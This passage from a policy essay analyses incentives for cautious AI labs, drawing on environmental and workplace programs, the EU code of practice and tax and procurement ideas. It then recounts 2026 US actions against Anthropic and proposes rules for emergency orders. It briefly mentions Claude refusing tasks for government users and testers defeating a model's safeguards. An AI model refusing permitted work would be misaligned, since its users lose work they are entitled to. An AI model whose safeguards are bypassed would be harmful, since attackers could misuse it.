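Innes and Sam found that joining 33/50 led to fewer inspections, although EPA said that joining was "enforcement neutral" and would bring members no relief from inspections. By 1995, joining had reduced the number of inspections at a member's factory by 37% in one of their statistical models, and the chance of any inspection by 26% in another. It had also reduced the chance of an enforcement action, such as a violation notice or a lawsuit, by 44%. These estimates exclude the additional drop in inspections that members earned by polluting less.

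Companies seem to have expected this. An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a company's chance of joining by 12 percentage points, from an average of about 50%. Lighter inspection was worth most to the companies that inspectors had visited most, and very little to clean companies they rarely visited. Offering it could be a sensible way to recruit heavy polluters, but it is a poor way to reward companies that were already careful.

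An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by rewarding participants with fewer investigations. If Lab N has been investigated twice and Lab R never has, that reward gives Lab N the stronger reason to join. Faster reviews or access to government computers would be useful to both labs.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry created Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the main US trade association had to follow its codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbors. At first the association relied mostly on peer pressure, without outside checks or meaningful penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

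The industry as a whole was still getting cleaner. In the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. An industry representative replied that the program had since replaced its old codes and added a security program with outside verification.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two reasons such a program might fail. One is adverse selection, since dirty companies have the most to gain from a good reputation. The other is moral hazard, because members may relax after joining if outsiders cannot see who is following the codes. Moral hazard can make a program worse than no program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical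 methods meant to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. Their paper *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership made accidents about 69% less likely. A plausible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the member's own plant and embarrass the whole industry, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, an industry code for AI would work better against failures that hurt the labs themselves, such as a stolen model, than against harm to other people that nobody can trace to a particular lab.

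Since 2005, Responsible Care has required every member to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King sees impartial checks as one mark of an effective program and a threat from government or outside activists as another, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

### Performance Track and workplace safety

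Performance Track tried to admit only good performers. From June 2000, a factory could apply if it had a record of complying with environmental law, a system for managing its environmental effects, and specific goals for further improvement. It also had to reach out to its community and report its progress every year. Members became a low priority for routine inspections, and Innes and Sam list other benefits such as less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits, and faster reviews of water permits.

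About 550 facilities belonged to the program by the end, a tiny fraction of those EPA regulates. The policy researchers Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied it for years and found no good evidence that its members were the country's top environmental performers. Members stood out more for their interest in working with government and the community. Other facilities with similar environmental results did not apply, so the rewards depended partly on how much a manager valued recognition.

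EPA's inspector general reported in 2007 that only 2 of 30 sampled members had met all their improvement goals. A factory that met three of four ambitious goals may still have done more than one that set none. More seriously, the inspector general found that some members had worse records on compliance or toxic releases than was typical for their industry. The new administration closed the program in March 2009, after a critical newspaper investigation in December 2008, and facilities that had earned their place lost the program's benefits along with those that had not.

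It is hard to tell how much OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs improve workplace safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites injury rates at member sites about 50% below industry averages as evidence that recognition works. But a site normally needs a low injury rate to join, so the gap mostly reflects OSHA's admission criteria. To measure the programs' effect, researchers would have to compare members with sites that were equally safe beforehand but never joined. Managers may also discourage workers from reporting injuries to keep the site's rate under the limit.

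GAO reviewed these programs in 2009, after membership had grown from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. It found that OSHA had no adequate way to ensure that only qualified sites took part and had not set goals for measuring whether the programs worked. Workers had died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's files did not show what its staff had done to review those sites' membership, and some sites remained members despite serious safety problems that had contributed to deaths.

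A status that a company can lose could still be a powerful incentive. Innes and Sam describe a theory by the economist Harrington, in which regulators concentrate on "bad" firms so that "good" firms obey even when fines are low. If a precaution costs *k*, a company will take it when

*k ≤ p(F + V),*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught without it, *F* is the fine and *V* is the value of the status it would lose. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, a lab will spend up to $100,000 on the precaution. If it would also lose benefits worth $50 million, it will spend up to $5.1 million. But if its good status lowers the chance of detection to 1%, the figure drops to $510,000. A regulator should therefore reward trusted labs with something other than freedom from inspection, and must be willing to remove them.

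### Signing the EU's code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers rewards on top of a binding law, the AI Act. The act requires developers to document their models and adopt a copyright policy, and requires those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

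| | Company that signs and follows the code | Company that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that it obeys the act | It can rely on the code | It has to show that its own methods are adequate |
| Contact with the European Commission | The Commission focuses on whether it follows the code | It may get more requests for information and access to its models |
| Size of a fine | The Commission may take its commitments under the code into account | It has no such commitments to cite |
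| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. For the first year, which ended on that date, it had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Signatories can still be fined, because following the code does not conclusively prove that they are obeying the act.

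The financial advantage may be small. A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined at most €300 million. If it had a 5% chance of that fine each year, and its commitments under the code reduced the fine by a fifth, signing would save it an average of €3 million a year. For most signatories, the clearer path to compliance probably matters more.

A company gets these benefits for meeting the code and gets nothing more for exceeding it. If Lab R keeps a model off the market for three months longer than the code would require, it gains no further advantage over Lab N, which follows the code exactly. If Lab R doesn't sign and uses stronger precautions of its own design, it could be worse off, because it would have to answer more questions. The extra questions are reasonable at first, because officials know less about Lab R's methods. To stay neutral, the Commission could treat Lab R like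 a signatory once the lab has shown that its methods protect at least as well as the code's.

Signatories with the most powerful models give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports. The office needs to verify that the tests took place, that the company sells the same model it tested, and that the safeguards still work after release. Small developers could find this paperwork hard to manage, although the code allows them simpler ways to comply. Open-weight developers may also struggle to meet commitments to monitor a model after release, because they cannot see how most people use it.

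### Catalytic regulation

Arbel proposes a wider set of rewards under the name "catalytic regulation", partly because mandates face strong opposition in the United States. The government would give labs tax credits for safety research and customers a credit, perhaps 10%, for using certified AI services. Labs that showed leadership in safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. The proposal also includes a presidential medal and a public ranking of labs that solve safety problems.

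Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a reason to develop drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the Act's tax credit changed which projects they spent it on. Arbel argues that AI labs need a similar incentive, since OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time to a safety team but gave it only 1% to 2%. The customer credit could also influence foreign developers, as American tax incentives for energy efficiency led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign their products.

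The difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general ability, and proposes audits. But Arbel also argues that modest safety subsidies would not make it worthwhile for labs to devise elaborate schemes to divert the money to other research. Arbel underestimates how much a lab could gain by simply doing the research it had planned and relabeling some of it as safety work. With a 20% credit, relabeling $500 million of research would earn the lab $100 million.

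Congress could try to pay only for new research by crediting increases over the previous year, but this would bring back the baseline problem. Say Lab R spends 200 on safety research every year, and Lab N raises its spending from 20 to 60:

| Credit of 20% on | Lab R gets | Lab N gets |
|---|---|---|
| All safety research | 40 | 12 |
| The increase over last year | 0 | 8 |
| Spending above a fixed 50 | 30 | 2 |

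The fixed threshold costs the government less than a credit on everything and still treats Lab R better than Lab N. But a fixed threshold would shut out a startup that can spend only 10, so the threshold should rise with a lab's size. Because many young labs make losses, the credit should also be refundable, meaning the government pays it even to a company that owes no tax.

The customer credit has a different weakness because it rewards sales of certified models. A lab that withholds a model earns nothing from it, while a competitor selling a certified model gets a price advantage. The credit therefore favors adding safeguards over withholding a model. This may be right for a model that safeguards can make safe, but it gives labs no reason to withhold one that nobody should release yet. Certification would also have to cover each new version, since a lab could otherwise get a cautious model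 certified and then make it less cautious.

Arbel expects prestige to be hard to fake, because a lab cannot pretend to have solved a technical problem. This is plausible for a prize given for a published discovery that other researchers can test, but less so for a general safety award, as OSHA's experience with its worksite flags suggests. Arbel also says that these incentives "foreclose nothing", but in Maxwell and colleagues' model, visible voluntary progress can reduce public demand for a law. However, research funded by the credits could help legislators learn which safeguards work and write a better law later.

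### Procurement preferences and trusted-developer status

A government can also favor careful labs when it buys AI. For example, officials can add 10% to every bid from a lab without safety certification when they compare offers. If uncertified Lab N bids $100 million, officials treat the bid as $110 million, so certified Lab R can win with a bid of $109 million. The preference costs taxpayers up to $10 million on this contract. That amount could pay for an audit, but it is far less than the sales a frontier lab gives up by withholding a major model.

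A government could use procurement to reward withholding more directly by buying restricted access to models that labs keep off the general market. A lab that withheld a model with dangerous cyber abilities could sell access to the defenders of hospitals, power grids and water systems. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview shows that such an arrangement is feasible. The government would need to check that the model has dangerous abilities, that only approved defenders can use it and that the lab is not selling the same abilities elsewhere. It should also keep the work open to smaller labs, since requirements such as existing security clearances would limit it to companies that already have federal contracts.

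Government purchasing can also penalize caution, as the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic over limits on military use showed. A preference for "safe" suppliers would do little to reward caution if an agency could reject a certified lab for refusing to drop its safeguards. The rules could therefore assign certification to a body other than the purchasing agency and bar that agency from counting a lab's published restrictions against it unless they conflict with a stated need of the contract.

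Trusted-developer status would apply beyond a single contract. A lab that passed demanding checks might get faster government testing, simpler paperwork and early access to information about threats. EPA's and OSHA's programs suggest that the status should expire after a year or two and a serious incident should trigger a public review with a deadline. Inspectors should verify what the lab does, partly through unannounced checks of its internal models, rather than rely on its management system or its willingness to attend meetings.

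Requiring several years of good conduct would exclude every new company, however careful. Regulators could instead offer provisional status to any lab that passes the same inspection and agrees to more frequent checks for its first year. They could also pay for a small lab's first inspection, which might cost $2 million, a trivial amount for a frontier developer but a serious expense for a startup. Promises to monitor customers would not apply to open-weight developers, so they would need a separate test based on what their models can do once users remove the safeguards.

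## When officials act against a lab that restricted its models

Officials who can reward a careful lab can usually punish it too. Their powers over purchasing and exports let them act against a single company within hours, sometimes without publishing a reason. The US government used such powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February, the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk after it refused to drop two limits on military use. In June, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep its two newest models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide.

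### The Pentagon dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

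That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and told all companies that do business with the military to end commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones. He signed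 the formal designation on March 3. No US company had received this label before, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation.

Hegseth relied on two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation under the 2010 law and both orders of February 27 |
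| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | The judges refuse to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they consider the case |
| August 27 | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims and blocks the designation permanently |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Two of three judges uphold the designation under the 2018 law |

In March, Judge Lin rejected "the Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur (Reason, *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In April, the appeals court weighed the interests differently, setting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

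Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2010 law, which she read as covering covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Its lawyers later stopped defending that claim, since Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. They also conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors.

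After Lin ruled against the designation, the Pentagon official Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law, so the announcement was less defiant than it sounds. Even a complete victory might not have brought the business back. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Michael had said in June that the Pentagon was about two thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology.

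On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. While both rulings stand, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain but can compete for work at other agencies and do unrelated business with defense contractors.

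### A right to criticize but no right to a contract

Under Lin's ruling, the government may not punish a company for criticizing it, and without a real emergency it must give the company notice and a hearing before labeling it a security risk. The ruling does not give Anthropic a right to the Pentagon's business. Lin had already written in March, in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that choosing an AI product was the department's "prerogative", and Anthropic agreed.

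Suppose Lab R refuses to let an agency use its model for surveillance, and its chief executive explains why in a newspaper. The agency may buy from Lab N instead, but under Lin's ruling it may not respond to the article by telling every contractor to abandon Lab R. Would the ruling also protect Lab R if it refused the same term but said nothing in public?

Free speech law might not protect a lab that restricted its models. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) describes Anthropic's stance as principled but argues that "the refusal itself is not speech". Washington Monthly's *The Pentagon’s Orwellian Case Against Anthropic* (2026) replies, in effect, that a company's published ethical commitments would lose protection as soon as officials called them conduct. Judge Lin did not have to settle this, because Anthropic had argued its position in public for weeks.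 A lab that had not spoken publicly would have to rely mostly on its right to a hearing and on the limits Congress wrote into the procurement laws.

The D.C. Circuit has greatly weakened those limits. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law requires no bad intent. The majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

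Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop hostile suppliers who act by deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor that can enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product. Her objection is strong because that description fits almost any lab that builds its safety rules into a model. The majority relied on Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. A lab without such limits would have given the government less evidence.

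Losing the Pentagon agreement would cost Anthropic at most $200 million in revenue, which is an ordinary cost of restraint and part of *c*. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone, at least ten times as much. The loss beyond the agreement is a burden that the government added, part of *B_R*.

### What the Pentagon was punishing

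The evidence that the Pentagon punished the restriction itself is fairly direct. Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by the deadline. In his memo justifying it, Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law. The D.C. Circuit also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, and rejected the free speech claim for that reason.

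Lin found better evidence that officials were punishing criticism. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, but no one at the Pentagon recorded a supply chain concern until after the dispute reached the press. In his memo, Michael complained of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement.

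Poor relations between Anthropic and the administration probably made the dispute worse. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and posted his order more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei claimed that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for favoring AI regulation, but this is one party's view of its opponent's motives. Comparing OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic wanted would be more informative, because if the Pentagon accepted similar limits from OpenAI, it was not objecting to the limits themselves.

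The government's defenders believe the risk was real. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that when a supplier has control over lawful military uses, it is uncertain whether its product will work when needed. The D.C. Circuit cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Lin gives a milder account of what seem to be the same events. In one, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a question, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

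The breadth of the measures is more consistent with punishment than with protection. A worry about refusals is a good reason to buy from another company, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Michael wrote to Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic was punished for restraint or for criticism, because it refused and criticized at the same time. The distinction mattered in court but matters less to another lab deciding what to do, since the safest course either way is to accept the Pentagon's terms. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

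### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and limited its counterpart, Mythos 5, to selected users. Three days after the launch, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone that evening. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein had supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case but considers the legal basis for the letter at least plausible.

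Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. It points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from all countries. Export law covers the release of technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

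The government eased the order in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again in late June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organizations. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other labs could not learn from them what the government expects.

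### Explanations for the June order

Someone outside the government, reportedly at Amazon, had told officials about a weakness in Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In his account, the administration used export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter.

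If Sacks is right, the government punished a lab for not being cautious enough. The request was reasonable if the weakness was serious and Anthropic had time to respond. Neither side has published enough to show whether both were true.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling the Mythos models the "emblematic example" of AI's danger to national security. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, as writing, "One reaps what one sows." It is believable that officials who have read a lab's own warnings would take a report about its model more seriously than the same report about a rival's. But LeCun was not describing how officials reached their decision, and no published document shows that they relied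 on the essay.

Amodei had also asked for the government to be able to block dangerous models. But he wanted it to act on outside assessors' findings, with protection against political favoritism, and the June order had neither.

The best evidence that poor relations played a part is that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

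OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic as a Pentagon supplier, so hostility toward Anthropic cannot explain everything the government did. But OpenAI's customers had not started to rely on GPT-5.6, while Anthropic had to switch off a product already in use. Sacks would answer that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, cooperated.

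Most likely, concern about cyberattacks led officials to act and bad relations made them act more harshly. Little evidence suggests that they meant to punish caution, but the order may still have penalized it because of what triggered the order. Suppose testers get past the safeguards on Lab R's model in one attempt out of ten, while Lab N's equally capable model has no safeguards and always complies. If officials act whenever someone defeats a safeguard, they will act only against Lab R. They should instead assess what an attacker can do with each model.

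### Rules for using these powers

A limit on computing power that covers all frontier companies leaves officials little room to single one out. Governments will still sometimes need to act against a particular model, so the rules for doing so matter. On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Under the framework, labs could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, compared with up to 90 days in an earlier plan. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

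| Safeguard against misuse | Pentagon designation | June 12 order | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Definitions in two statutes | None | A classified test decides which models it covers |
| Equal application | No other US company labeled | Comparable models stayed on sale | Depends on which labs take part |
| Reasons | Memo that Anthropic saw only after suing | No specific threat disclosed publicly | Few public details |
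| Notice | A three-day ultimatum, but no chance to answer the risk findings | Reportedly as little as 90 minutes | Up to 30 days of testing before release |
| Review | Temporary relief after four weeks, under one of the two laws | Private negotiation for 19 days | No binding order to appeal |

The framework looks gentler than the other two, but labs could not easily tell how it would affect them. The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose its details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The Lawfare article concluded that the framework and the actions against Anthropic and OpenAI together amounted to a licensing system in practice. As with incident reports, a lab that joins has no assurance that officials won't use what it shares against it, and the Atlantic Council article warns that companies may stop sharing.

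Published criteria would let a lab predict when the government will act. They should name the dangerous abilities, such as breaking into power grids without human help, and state how serious a weakness must be before officials can suspend a model. The government can disclose which abilities it tests for and still keep the exact test questions secret, since labs could otherwise train their models to pass.

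Equal application means that an order against one model should cover every model that is as dangerous in practice. Suppose Lab R earns $10 million a day from a model that officials suspend for 19 days, which loses it $190 million in sales. If a tenth of its customers switch to Lab N and stay there, Lab R loses another $365 million over the following year. If the order had covered both labs, Lab R would still have lost the $190 million but probably few customers. To know whether the order should cover Lab N's model, officials would have to test it before acting or very soon afterwards.

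The written reasons for acting against a lab should come from someone with no stake in the dispute. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The Atlantic Council article proposes that the Commerce Department restrict a model only after a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing office. The center would need more money and staff, and it would be only partly independent because it is part of the Commerce Department.

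Officials should also explain why a narrower measure would not work. The 2010 law requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive options, and Lin found no sign that it had done so. In June, the government could perhaps have asked Anthropic to switch off Fable's cyber functions for everyone. That would have dealt with the reported danger better than a nationality test, since Americans can commit cyberattacks too.

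Advance notice lets a lab correct officials' mistakes and fix real weaknesses before it loses customers. The Pentagon's main fear, that Anthropic could shut Claude down in the middle of an operation, rested on a misunderstanding that the company could have cleared up quickly. A lab that has given the government a model for testing and received no objection should get advance notice of any later order, unless new evidence shows an immediate danger. That would give careful labs a reason to take part in the voluntary framework.

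The government can write the terms it wants into every supplier's contract. In January 2026, Hegseth's department adopted a policy of requiring "any lawful use" clauses in all its AI contracts. Like the procurement preferences discussed earlier, this policy affects which labs win government business. It disadvantages labs that restrict military use, but it is public and treats all suppliers alike, and a lab that refuses the terms loses only the Pentagon's business. Anthropic would have had a much weaker complaint if the Pentagon had done nothing more.

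### Emergencies

A government cannot always wait for a hearing before it acts. If attackers are using a model to shut down hospitals, people could die during a week's notice. Publishing detailed reasons could also show other attackers how to use a weakness before the lab has fixed it.

When national security is urgent, the 2018 law lets the Pentagon act before giving notice and a chance to respond, provided it gives both as soon as practicable. The D.C. Circuit held that this later notice and chance to respond were enough for Anthropic. Lin, who reviewed the designation under the other law, found no emergency, partly because the Pentagon tests every new version of Claude and decides whether to install it. Hegseth had also arranged to keep using Claude for up to six months. That is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat, although a military may have to keep using a tool it distrusts until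 a replacement is ready.

A simple calculation shows when acting first makes sense. Let *q* be the chance that a reported danger is real, *H* the harm it would cause each day and *L* the daily cost of suspending the model. Immediate suspension is worthwhile if

*qH > L.*

If *H* is $50 million and *L* is $10 million, officials should act when they think the danger is at least 20% likely to be real. At 30%, they should suspend the model, even though the danger is probably not real. A mistaken suspension would waste $190 million if it lasted 19 days, but $30 million if a review ended it after 3 days. A quick review is worth more when officials may act on weaker evidence.

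The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials send their finding to congressional committees within 48 hours and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing them. Both ideas are sensible, but a 30-day limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 19 days. A seven-day limit would put more pressure on officials to test their evidence. During that week, an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the secret material, and the lab could see as much of the material as needed to fix the problem. The government could publish its reasons once the weakness can no longer be exploited.

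If an order has a short time limit, a lab could delay its answers until the order expires. The reviewer should therefore be able to extend the order by a few days at a time if the lab does not cooperate. Officials might also call every dispute an emergency to avoid giving notice. Requiring the government to pay for a lab's losses when a reviewer finds that officials had no reasonable basis to act would discourage this. It could also make officials hesitate when the danger is real, but limiting the payment to sales lost during the suspension would reduce that risk.
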